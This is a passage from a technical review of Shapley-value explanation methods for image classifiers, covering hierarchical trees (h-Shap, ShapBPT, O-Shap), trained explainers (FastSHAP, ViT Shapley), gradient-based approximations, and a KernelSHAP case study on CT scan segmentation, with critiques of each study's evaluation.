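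Teneggi and colleagues designed h-Shap for images that are positive if and only if some part of them contains the concept of interest, such as a blood smear with at least one infected cell. Their exactness result uses a stricter, pixel-level version of this assumption, under which the model's score is 1 if at least one important pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. The k important pixels are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k, and the rest have zero. With s = 1 and τ = 0, h-Shap computes these values exactly. A binary Owen tree generally gives different values. For example, if three pixels are important and the tree separates one of them from the other two, that pixel gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

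For larger minimum regions, a theorem bounds the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the exact one, where 1 means that the two are proportional:

$$\text{similarity} \ge \max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right\}$$

Here k is the number of important pixels. With regions of 100 pixels, the first term guarantees a similarity of only 0.1. The proof also gives the actual similarity, which is the square root of the fraction of highlighted pixels that are important. If half the highlighted pixels are important, the similarity is 0.71.

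Real classifiers rarely satisfy the pixel-level assumption, because one pixel of a cell isn't enough to recognise an infection. The minimum region therefore has to be roughly as large as the concept. Teneggi and colleagues show on a malaria image that regions somewhat smaller than the cell still work, but the map fails with regions of 5 by 5 pixels.

Objects that cross a boundary cause a related problem. Suppose an infected cell lies at the centre of the image and the classifier needs to see all four quarters of it. In the first game, each quadrant gets a value of 1/4. But when h-Shap examines one quadrant with the other three masked, the score is always zero, so h-Shap discards everything. An Owen tree would continue, because some of its contexts keep the rest of the cell visible. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the partition and averaging the results, which would help if some shifts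 place the whole cell in one quadrant.

h-Shap was tested on three tasks with known targets: crosses among other shapes in synthetic images, malaria parasites at one stage of development in blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, and green traffic lights in street scenes of 960 by 1,280. In all three, h-Shap had higher F₁ scores against the annotations than the other Shapley-based methods, including Partition Explainer, and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Grad-CAM was even faster but less accurate.

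However, the scoring favours h-Shap. Teneggi and colleagues counted every attribution above one millionth as highlighted. Partition Explainer spreads leftover credit over whole regions, so faint attributions across a large area count against it as much as a bright spot in the wrong place. h-Shap gives exactly zero to everything it discards. The tasks also closely match h-Shap's assumption, since one cross, parasite or green light is enough for a positive label. The gap between the methods could be much smaller for a classifier that combines evidence from several parts of an object.

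### ShapBPT: a tree that follows the image

Rashid and colleagues keep the Owen formula and the adaptive search but replace the rectangles. Their method, ShapBPT, uses a binary partition tree, a structure from image compression and segmentation research. Construction starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j) = \text{colour}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}.$$

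All three quantities describe the merged region. The colour term sums the squared differences between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, so regions of similar colour merge early. The area term keeps the tree from becoming too unbalanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged outlines. After n − 1 merges, only the whole image is left. The explanation then runs through the merges in reverse, splitting the regions that matter most.

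The purpose is to reach an object in fewer splits. If the first split separates a white dog from a green lawn, two model runs can be enough to outline the dog, whereas rectangles need many small pieces along its edge. In a test on 100 images with 100 model runs each, removing the colour term lowered the best overlap with the annotated object by 24%, and removing the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

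The main evaluation consists of seven experiments with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. Rashid and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores and two Jaccard-based measures of overlap with annotations. One is the highest overlap at any threshold, and the other is the average over all thresholds.

| Images | Model | Number of images | ShapBPT's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 574 | Slightly behind rectangles on insertion, ahead on the rest |
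| ImageNet | Ideal additive model | 574 | Ahead of rectangles at every budget |
| ImageNet | Swin transformer | 621 | Best on all four scores |
| MS-COCO | YOLO11s object detector | 274 | Ahead of rectangles on most scores |
| CelebA faces | Convolutional network | 400 (106 or 436 elsewhere in the paper) | Strong, especially on overlap |
| Hazelnuts with defects | Anomaly detector | 280 | Clearly ahead, especially on overlap |
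| ImageNet | ViT-Base-16 | 593 | Clearly ahead of rectangles |

The comparison with rectangles isolates the effect of the tree, since both versions use the same formula and the same budgets. The insertion and deletion scores also use equal fractions of the pixels for every method, which avoids the problem of unequal units in the MorphoSHAP comparison. But the overlap scores partly measure how well a tree follows colour edges, which human annotators also follow, regardless of what the network relies on.

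The ideal additive model removes this objection. Its score is the fraction of the annotated object's pixels that are visible, so every pixel in the object has the same known Shapley value and all others have zero. The model has no interactions, so the Owen values of a complete tree would equal the Shapley values, and any error comes from stopping early. Few other image tests have exact Shapley values for single pixels. ShapBPT was more accurate than rectangles at all three budgets. In a further test with 100 to 2,000 runs, rectangles needed a much larger budget to reach similar scores.

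On the same game, KernelSHAP with single pixels, 2,000 paired runs and the minimum-norm rule would keep only about 2% of each pixel's deviation from the average. The tree does better because it assumes that neighbouring pixels of similar colour have similar attributions. That assumption suits this model particularly well because every pixel of the object matters equally. A real network's output may depend on only a small part of a uniformly coloured area.

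The MorphoSHAP study compared ShapBPT with KernelSHAP, but none of these seven experiments did. The method most similar to KernelSHAP that they include is LIME, with one superpixel for every five model runs.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four heatmaps for each of four images by how much each heatmap helped them understand the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
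|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over rectangles is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00008). Its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME are less certain (p = 0.079 and 0.092). Four images are too few to represent the range of photographs, and the students had a background in machine learning. They said afterwards that they liked the clear, crisp presentation. This supports displaying regions with natural outlines, but the students could not check which map described the network correctly.

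### O-Shap: a tree that uses the model's scores

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object to both rectangles and SLIC superpixels because they can be inconsistent across levels. They require the positive T-property, which means that if the model recognises a class in a small region, it must also recognise that class in every larger region of the tree containing the small one. Rectangles can violate this because the model may recognise a dog in a rectangle around its face but not in a larger rectangle with a cluttered background.

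O-Shap starts with segments from an edge detector. It runs the model on each segment alone and merges neighbours with similar scores. A region that supports the class is therefore unlikely to merge early with one that opposes it, so their effects are less likely to cancel before the search reaches them.

The proof that these trees satisfy the requirement assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores, which is not generally true of neural networks. In the dog photograph, the head scores 0.2 and the body 0.1, but together they score 0.6 instead of the average, 0.15. Interactions can also push the merged score below both parts' scores, and then the property may fail. The Owen value does not need this property, because its axioms hold for any fixed tree, including one made of rectangles.

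The printed formulas also contain an error. For the Shapley value, Zhou and colleagues give a coalition of size s the weight $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}$, but the correct formula divides by the binomial coefficient. With their weights, the three regions of the dog photograph would get 0.833, 0.533 and 0.133, which total 1.5 instead of 0.8. Both of their Owen value formulas contain the same error, while the version by Rashid and colleagues is correct. It may be only a misprint, but anyone who implements the formulas as printed will get attributions with the wrong total, unless every region splits into exactly two parts, which makes the coefficients all 1.

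On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, Zhou and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of attribution on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

Of the three methods, O-Shap overlaps best with object outlines but agrees least with bounding boxes, and h-Shap is about five times faster. The table doesn't test the argument about consistency, because it leaves out the versions of the method that use rectangles and SLIC regions. Zhou and colleagues compare those versions through example heatmaps, where O-Shap looks more precise. The ShapBPT experiments are therefore better evidence that the choice of tree matters.

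The running time also shows that O-Shap can't be computing exact values for every pixel. Zhou and colleagues say it needs between n² and n³ evaluations, and for 50,176 pixels even n² is 2.5 billion. A ResNet-50 can't process that many masked images in 2.52 seconds, so the implementation must stop at larger regions or use some approximation.

### Detail per model run and dependence on the tree

A tree uses model runs efficiently for users who accept Owen values. Computing exact Owen values for all 196 cells of a 14 by 14 grid takes 28,842 runs. By the earlier estimate, KernelSHAP needs about 112,000 runs on the same grid to reduce its typical error to a quarter of the mean attribution. Adaptive splitting can reduce the number of runs much further when the evidence is in one compact area.

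In return, the attributions depend on where the tree places its first splits. Suppose a classifier recognises an object only if ten particular cells are all visible, nine to the left of the image's centre line and one to the right. Each of the ten has a Shapley value of 0.1. If the first split follows the centre line, the cell on the right gets an Owen value of 0.5, and the other nine share the remaining 0.5. Moving the object one cell to the left would put all ten on one side and remove this particular imbalance, although the classifier might treat both images identically.

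A tree based on colour is less likely to cut through an object at the first split, but it still can if the object has several colours. The tree may also change when the image changes slightly, because each merge affects all later ones.

Repeating the explanation with a different tree shows how much the result depends on the tree. For rectangles, one can shift the cuts, and for ShapBPT, one can add a little noise to the colours used to build the tree without changing the classifier's input. Averaging over trees sometimes brings the result closer to the Shapley value. In the dog photograph, the average over all three trees equals the Shapley values of 0.433, 0.283 and 0.083. The average over every possible assignment of players to positions in the tree satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms, so it must equal the Shapley value. But most of these assignments scatter neighbouring cells across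 the tree, which loses the advantage of large connected regions.

Researchers could measure the difference directly on a 4 by 4 grid, where exact values of both kinds are feasible to compute. None of these studies reports that comparison for an image network, so it is unclear whether the choice of tree typically changes attributions by a few per cent or enough to reorder the most important regions.

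## Experiments with trained explainers and gradient approximations

Hierarchical methods need fewer model runs than KernelSHAP, but they also start from scratch for every image. To explain thousands of images, one can instead train a second network, called an explainer, that outputs all of an image's attributions at once. Someone with access to the classifier's internals can use its gradients, which give a value for every pixel in one backward pass.

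### FastSHAP: one regression for many images

KernelSHAP looks for n numbers that fit the masked scores of one image. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, look for the weights θ of a network whose outputs fit the masked scores of all training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\text{none}) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

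Here x is an image, φᵢ(x; θ) is the explainer's output for player i, and S is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and compute the explainer's attributions for each.
2. Correct the attributions so that they add up to v(all) − v(none).
3. Draw coalitions, mask the images and run the classifier on them.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the squared difference between the scores and the sums of the visible players' attributions.

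None of these steps requires known Shapley values. The loss for each image is lowest when the network outputs the exact Shapley values, so a sufficiently flexible network trained perfectly on unlimited data would produce them.

The correction in step 2 spreads any gap equally over the players, as in the worked regression on three regions. Jethani and colleagues prove that this never moves the estimates further from the true values. On census data, the average distance from the reference values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when it was applied only after training, and 0.023 when it was also applied during training. Adding a penalty for wrong totals to the loss worked less well.

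In their image experiments, however, they left out both the correction and the penalty, which changes the training target. In the three-region example, the best unconstrained fit is 0.32 for the head, 0.17 for the body and −0.03 for the grass, a total of only 0.46. Each value is 0.113 below its Shapley value, so the ranking is still right. In any game, the unconstrained fit shifts all attributions equally, because the regression's curvature differs only in the direction in which all attributions rise or fall together. A perfectly trained explainer would therefore rank the regions correctly without the constraint, and one correction at the end would restore the exact values.

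The correction may have helped during training on the census data because real training is imperfect. For 196 players, the problem's condition number is about 950 without the constraint and 1 with it. Gradient descent works poorly on problems with high condition numbers.

### FastSHAP's image scores

Jethani and colleagues explained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). The players were the 196 cells of a 14 by 14 grid. For the value function, they used a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from masked images. This reduces the distortion from an unnatural fill, but the attributions then describe how the surrogate responds to masking.

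The scores below measure how often a separate network, also trained on masked images, predicts the original label as the most important cells are removed (exclusion, lower is better) or added (inclusion, higher is better).

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Minutes per 1,000 Imagenette images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
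| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| KernelSHAP, zero fill | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 6.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes on Imagenette and 694 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, that is about as long as KernelSHAP with the surrogate takes to explain 250 images. FastSHAP still scored better than most of the other methods when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette training images.

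FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with the surrogate estimate the Shapley values of the same game, but one scores better on exclusion and the other on inclusion, so the scores can't show which is closer to the true values. Jethani and colleagues consider true Shapley values infeasible to compute for images, so they compared estimates with true values only on tabular data with 12 to 96 features. On three tabular datasets, plain KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match FastSHAP.

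The KernelSHAP baseline was also weak, because the SHAP library's default lasso selection probably gave many cells an attribution of exactly zero.

### ViT Shapley: a comparison with long KernelSHAP runs

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the same loss to vision transformers, again with 196 players, and restores the constraint. Its method, ViT Shapley, first fine-tunes the classifier to handle missing patches, then hides patches by blocking attention to them. The explainer starts from an existing vision transformer instead of random weights, because it needs many of the same visual features.

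On 100 ImageNette images, the explainer's attributions had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with reference values for the true class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. The reference values came from KernelSHAP runs long enough to pass a convergence test. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image to get as close to the reference as the explainer did, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The reference values are sampled estimates whose largest standard deviation can be up to a tenth of the range of attributions, so the explainer's correlation with the exact values may be somewhat higher.

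ViT Shapley's remaining error makes it score worse than the converged KernelSHAP values. Its deletion score was 0.691, compared with 0.589 for KernelSHAP, where lower is better. For classes other than the true one, its insertion score was 0.093, compared with 0.158. But the converged values took 30 minutes to two hours per image, while the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds. Training the explainer on ImageNette took 0.8 days, roughly the time paired KernelSHAP would need to reach the same accuracy on 290 images.

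The experiment also suggests that the residual of σ = 0.1 assumed in the earlier calculations is too low for some real classifiers. Revealing the patches in random order gave an insertion score of 0.951, so the classifier is usually confident after seeing a small part of the image. An additive fit has to raise the score steadily from about 0.1 to 1, which makes it wrong by about 0.4 on a typical half-covered image. In the extreme case where any few patches are enough for a confident prediction, the earlier approximation, adjusted for a residual that depends on coalition size, gives a typical error of 0.005 per patch after 120,000 unpaired runs, slightly more than the mean attribution.

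### Training on noisy estimates

An explainer can also learn from ordinary KernelSHAP estimates, even very noisy ones. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, run a cheap estimator once on each training image and train a network to predict the results with a plain squared loss. If the estimates are unbiased, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{squared error of the explainer} + \text{variance of the estimates}.$$

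The variance doesn't depend on the explainer, so minimising the loss also minimises the error. If the estimate for a dog's ear is too high in one photograph and too low in a similar one, nothing in the images indicates which estimate is too high, so the network's best prediction is between the two. The noise averages out across images, as it would across more coalitions for a single image.

Of the three estimators tested, SGD-Shapley, which solves the regression by gradient descent, had the smallest squared error but a noticeable bias. Bias doesn't average out in training, and a network trained on SGD-Shapley's estimates was less accurate than the estimates themselves.

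The results were much better when the explainer was trained on KernelSHAP estimates. The reference values, for the same 196 players, came from KernelSHAP runs of a million samples on 100 images. An explainer trained on estimates from only 512 samples per image was about as accurate as a 20,000-sample run. The training itself takes little computation, since 50 passes over the data require about as much as running the model on 183 masked images per training image. With the same total computation of 2,440 model runs per image, the trained explainer was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs for datasets of 250 to about 10,000 images. FastSHAP was about as accurate for the same computation and slightly more accurate when the most computation was allowed.

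The choice between the two training methods could matter more when the players are single pixels. A network trained on KernelSHAP's flattened minimum-norm maps would learn to produce flat maps too. FastSHAP never solves a regression for an individual image, so it doesn't have this bias, but that doesn't guarantee it can learn accurate values for so many players.

### Errors that sampling does not remove

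Anyone who doubts a KernelSHAP explanation can sample more coalitions until the attributions stabilize. A trained explainer gives the same answer every time, and its error on a particular image depends on its architecture, its training data and how well the training went. Running the classifier more often on that image doesn't change the error unless one uses the results to retrain or correct the explainer. Correcting the sum of the attributions doesn't reveal the error either, because a badly wrong map can have the right total.

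Trained explainers are riskiest on unusual images. Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark that appears in one of every 10,000 photographs. A training set of a few thousand images may not include the watermark, and the explainer's map for a watermarked photograph could then show the attributions of an ordinary one. Users often want explanations in order to discover such behaviour. Covert and colleagues found that their explainers also worked on images outside the training set, but those images came from the same dataset, so the experiments provide little evidence about photographs of a different kind.

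There are several ways to check an explainer, each with limits. The most direct is a long KernelSHAP run on a sample of images, which should include unusual ones. The loss on held-out images is cheaper. In the ViT Shapley study, Covert and colleagues prove that it bounds the average distance from the true values. Because the constrained regression has equal curvature in all directions, the squared version of their bound is an equality:

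$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 = 2H\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{*})$$

L*, the loss of the exact Shapley values, is the average of σ² over the images. The difference between two explainers' losses therefore gives the difference in their mean squared errors, which helps in choosing between them. But L* is usually unknown, and even a large error can add little to the loss compared with L*. For 196 players, a typical error of 0.005 per patch raises the loss by 0.0004, while L* is 0.01 even if σ is just 0.1.

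Two short KernelSHAP runs per image could replace one long run for estimating the explainer's average squared error. For each player, the calculation subtracts the explainer's attribution from each run's estimate and multiplies the two differences, then adds up the products across players. If the runs use independent coalitions and are nearly unbiased, their noise cancels on average, and the mean of these sums over many images estimates the squared error. With two runs of 2,440 samples on each of 1,000 images, this would take about a twentieth of the model evaluations that Covert and colleagues used for their million-sample references. It gives only an average, so it wouldn't identify the individual images on which the explainer fails.

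Retraining the explainer with a different random seed is another partial check. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.76 on another. With a tenth of the data, sampled anew each time, the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.40. Disagreement proves that at least some of the explainers are wrong, but they may all be wrong even when they agree, because they may share the same bias.

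### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends the idea. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains an explainer for weighted variants of the Shapley value and explains 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) trains one network to produce both the prediction and its attributions, adding the Shapley loss to the usual prediction loss. This suits people building a new classifier, but it can't explain an existing one. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses FastSHAP with visual tokens and the words of the question as players.

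Stiller and colleagues train an explainer that works on grids of different sizes. It predicts a density over space, which the user can convert into attributions for any chosen grid. The same explainer gave results close to those of RegressionMSR on an 8 by 8 grid and a 16 by 16 grid with 256 players. The models they explain simulate physical processes such as heat flow, so the result may not hold for image classifiers.

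The largest explainer among these successors, from *CASPER* (Rai, Verma and Somya, 2026), has 4,485 players. It is a U-Net, a network that outputs one value per pixel, trained to explain a classifier that looks for gravitational waves in spectrograms of 65 by 69 pixels. Rai and colleagues call its outputs pixel-wise Shapley values but never compare them with sampled ones. They describe their training masks only as random. If each pixel is hidden by a coin toss instead of with KernelSHAP's probabilities, the explainer learns something closer to LIME's coefficients. The printed loss is also wrong, because it squares only the change in the classifier's output and not the whole difference. Masking the 1% of pixels with the largest attributions lowered the classifier's confidence by about 0.05, but they report no corresponding figure for random pixels, so this is weak evidence even that the ranking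 is useful.

Pixel-level training can also fail completely. In *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series such as heart recordings, a convolutional explainer produced only the average of its targets until it received each point's position as an extra input.

### Deep SHAP and Gradient Explainer

A neural network's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input number. Backpropagation calculates it for all 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image in one pass. The amount of computation depends on the size of the network and the image, but not on how many players the user divides the image into.

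However, a tiny change is different from masking. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability near 1, its gradient may be close to zero everywhere, even though hiding the dog would greatly change the score. The SHAP library has two methods that address this by comparing the image with reference images.

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside KernelSHAP, builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the image and on a reference, and records the input and output of every unit. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with gradients, and multiplies the result for each pixel by the pixel's difference from the reference. It repeats this for each reference and averages the values.

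Gradient Explainer uses expected gradients, the average of Integrated Gradients over many references:

$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier's score, x is the image, x′ is a random reference and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in random proportions, calculates the gradient at each blend and averages the results. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that averaging over references increases the computation both methods need, especially expected gradients, which also has to sample blends.

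| Method | Quantity it approximates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | Shapley values with hidden pixels taken from the references | Every layer, with a suitable rule for each operation |
| Gradient Explainer | Aumann–Shapley values, averaged over references | Gradients of the output with respect to the input |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley values of the chosen players and fill | The output only |

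Deep SHAP is fast because it treats the network as linear between the image and the reference. It combines the Shapley values of small components, but the result may not equal the Shapley value of the whole network. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024) lists Deep SHAP's assumptions as independent features and a linear model.

The Aumann–Shapley value is the counterpart of the Shapley value for infinitely many, infinitely small players. In the smooth physical models of Stiller and colleagues, the Shapley values approach the Aumann–Shapley value as the grid gets finer. This convergence is not guaranteed for an image classifier. Expected gradients uses faded blends in which every pixel is partly visible, whereas KernelSHAP shows or hides each pixel completely. A network may recognise a dog at half contrast but not one with half its pixels missing.

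Attributions from Deep SHAP and expected gradients can differ from Shapley values even for a single unit. Suppose the unit's output is max(0, 2a + b − 2), where a and b are 1 in the image and 0 in the reference. The output is 1 if both inputs are visible and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. In Deep SHAP, the unit's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, which gives a ratio of 1/3 and attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. In expected gradients, the slopes are zero for the first two thirds of the blend and 2 and 1 after that, so the attributions are also 2/3 and 1/3. Both methods give attributions proportional to the weights, although neither input alone raises the output above 0. Using more references of the same kind, or more blends, would not change this.

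### Agreement with Shapley values for single pixels

In the FastSHAP experiments, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP with a zero fill had similar inclusion and exclusion scores, but this doesn't show that their attributions agree. Gevaert and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that Deep SHAP did not always do better than DeepLIFT, which takes less computation, so averaging over references doesn't reliably improve the scores.

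There is some evidence that Integrated Gradients ranks patches differently from KernelSHAP. In the ViT Shapley study, Integrated Gradients had a deletion score of 0.930 on ImageNette, close to the 0.951 of a random order and far from the 0.589 of converged KernelSHAP. Two methods that ranked the patches in nearly the same order would have had similar scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the KernelSHAP score comes from only 100 images and Integrated Gradients used just ten blends per image. Expected gradients, which uses several references, might also do better.

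A proper test would compare the attributions themselves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) sets out how to do this for neural networks. It uses exact Shapley values when the input is small enough and otherwise samples until the estimates converge, then measures the size of the errors and the agreement in ranking.

None of these experiments shows that a trained explainer or a gradient method gives accurate Shapley values for single pixels in ordinary classifiers of 224 by 224 photographs. The best direct evidence is the correlation of nearly 0.8 on 196 patches. The pixel-level explainer in *CASPER* was not checked against reference values, and computing reliable ones for 50,176 pixels would take billions of model runs.

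Smaller images are easier to test. With the earlier assumptions of σ = 0.1 and a total of 0.8, a million model runs on a 28 by 28 digit would give a typical error of 0.0004 per pixel, about 7% of the average attribution of the non-black pixels. That would be accurate enough to compare trained explainers, Deep SHAP and Gradient Explainer pixel by pixel, if they all used the same fill.

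## A case study: KernelSHAP on CT segmentation

Medical scans make the sampling problem much worse because they add a third dimension. A computed tomography (CT) scan is a stack of X-ray slices. A study from April 2026 applied KernelSHAP to whole-body scans that average 237 by 512 by 512 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or 62 million voxels. With one player per voxel, paired sampling would need 124 million masked scans just to get a unique solution. That would take 14 years at the study's speed of about 3.6 seconds per masked scan. The researchers explained a scan in one to two and a half hours by using larger players and reusing some earlier results.

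### Turning a segmentation into a score

The study explains an nnU-Net, a network that marks which voxels belong to a target structure. The researchers developed their framework on lymph nodes, which doctors outline when they plan radiotherapy.

The network produces an output for every voxel, so v(S) must combine these outputs into one number. The user first chooses a region of interest, and only the outputs inside it count. The study compares four rules for combining them. The true-positive score measures how much of the target the network still detects. The Dice score measures the overlap between two sets of voxels, A and B, as 2|A ∩ B|/(|A| + |B|), and soft Dice does the same with probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. The false-positive score measures spurious activations.

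The first three scores show which parts of the body support the segmentation, and the fourth shows which parts cause errors. Each rule defines a different game, but the same masked scans can be used to compute all four scores.

### Cropping the scan and reusing patches

A whole scan is too large for the network to take in at once. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), which describes nnU-Net, explains that the network processes the scan in patches that overlap by half their width. The software then merges the predictions, giving more weight to the centre of each patch because accuracy falls towards the edges.

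A patch's output depends only on the voxels inside it, which allows two savings:

1. Find the patches that overlap the region of interest and crop the scan to the volume they cover. Nothing outside this volume can affect the score.
2. Run the network on the intact crop and store its output for every patch.
3. For each coalition, set the hidden players to −1,024 Hounsfield units, roughly the value of air on the CT intensity scale.
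4. Reuse the stored output for every patch that contains no hidden voxels, and run the network on the others.
5. Merge the patches with the usual weights and calculate the score.

Reusing patches saves time without changing v(S), so it has no effect on the Shapley values or the sampling error.

### Three kinds of player

The researchers compared three ways of dividing the crop. The first uses whole organs. The second uses regular blocks of equal size, with their centres arranged like stacked oranges. Their size is set in millimetres, so thick slices don't stretch the blocks. The third cuts these blocks along organ borders, so that no block contains parts of two organs.

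| Players | Number | Coalitions | Patches reused | Seconds per coalition | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | about 9 | 1,000 | 32.4% | 3.58 | 1 h 2 min |
| Regular blocks | several hundred | 2,000 | 15.0% | 4.41 | 2 h 32 min |
| Organ-aware blocks | several hundred | 2,000 | 30.2% | 3.57 | 2 h 3 min |

Running the network takes about 97% of the time in all three cases, so a faster regression solver would barely help. Reuse accounts for almost all of the difference in speed between the two kinds of block. If the time per coalition is proportional to the number of patches the network has to process, each coalition would take between 5.1 and 5.3 seconds without reuse in all three cases. Reuse therefore saves about 29 minutes per scan for organs, 26 for regular blocks and 51 for organ-aware blocks. These savings are worthwhile, but paired sampling saved far more in the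 tabular tests by Covert and Lee.

KernelSHAP often draws nearly full coalitions, which helps here. If a patch overlaps 56 of 400 blocks, all 56 are visible in about 15% of KernelSHAP's draws. That share would fall to about 1.5% if the sampler spread its draws evenly over the coalition sizes, as Leverage SHAP does, and to almost zero if it included each block by a coin toss, as LIME does. A more accurate sampler could therefore take longer per coalition on this kind of network.

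Using whole organs as features allows much more reuse than the researchers attempted. A patch that touches three organs has only eight possible contents, so the network needs to process it at most eight times, however many coalitions the user evaluates. The researchers suggest storing frequent combinations like these in future work.

Nine organs form only 512 coalitions, fewer than the budget of 1,000. Running each coalition once would give exact Shapley values in about half an hour, whereas 1,000 random draws with repeats would miss about 190 coalitions. Ten organs form 1,024 coalitions, so exact values would still take only about an hour.

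### Why regular blocks scored best

To test the attributions, the researchers plotted two deletion curves, which they call perturbation curves. For the first, they deleted the most relevant players first, and for the second, the least relevant. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the score along the first curve. ABPC, the area between the perturbation curves, is the average gap between the two. Higher values are better for both. The normalised versions rescale each curve so that the intact scan scores 1 and the fully masked scan scores 0.

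| Measure | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Organ-aware blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, AOPC | 0.202 | 0.986 | 0.258 |
| Dice, normalised AOPC | 0.775 | 0.986 | 0.900 |
| Dice, normalised ABPC | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.696 |
| True positives, normalised ABPC | 0.678 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| False positives, AOPC × 10⁴ | 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| False positives, normalised AOPC | 0.709 | 0.525 | 0.817 |
| False positives, normalised ABPC | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.665 |

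Regular blocks came first in 14 of the 16 combinations of score and metric. The researchers consider this comparison not entirely fair, because a regular block can contain the target. If the network has to find a lymph node, replacing the block that contains it with air makes the segmentation fail. An attribution map that ranks this block first is correct, but a doctor learns little from it about how the network uses the surrounding anatomy.

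The Dice scores show how large this effect is. Dividing the ordinary AOPC by the normalised one gives a rough estimate of how far the score falls when every player is hidden, which is about 1.0 for regular blocks, 0.29 for organ-aware blocks and 0.26 for whole organs. Hiding all the regular blocks therefore destroys the segmentation, while hiding all the organs leaves most of it intact. Anyone comparing kinds of region can make the same check by reporting the score of the fully masked image for each.

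An average Dice drop of 0.986 also requires the intact scan to score almost 1, so the study probably measures Dice against the network's own unmasked output. If so, the Dice maps show what keeps the prediction stable, whether or not it is correct.

### False positives and the effect of normalising

For false positives, normalising reverses the ranking, moving organ-aware blocks from last to first and regular blocks from first to last. By the same rough division, hiding all the regular blocks changes the false-positive score about four times as much as hiding all the organ-aware blocks. The organ-aware maps are better at giving the top ranks to the blocks that cause the change, but there is less change to explain.

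These maps also show that some blocks within the same organ increase false positives while others reduce them. A single value for the whole organ would hide this, as in the earlier example of the ear and the paw. The block-level detail could help someone debug the network if the differences between blocks are larger than the sampling error, which the study doesn't report.

Rescaling by the first and last points of the curve doesn't make the scores fully comparable. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Normalized AOPC* with two additive models of four inputs, one with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both outputs fall from 1 to 0 as the inputs are removed, and both sets of attributions are exact. Yet the AOPC is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. The CT study's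 rescaling would leave both scores unchanged.

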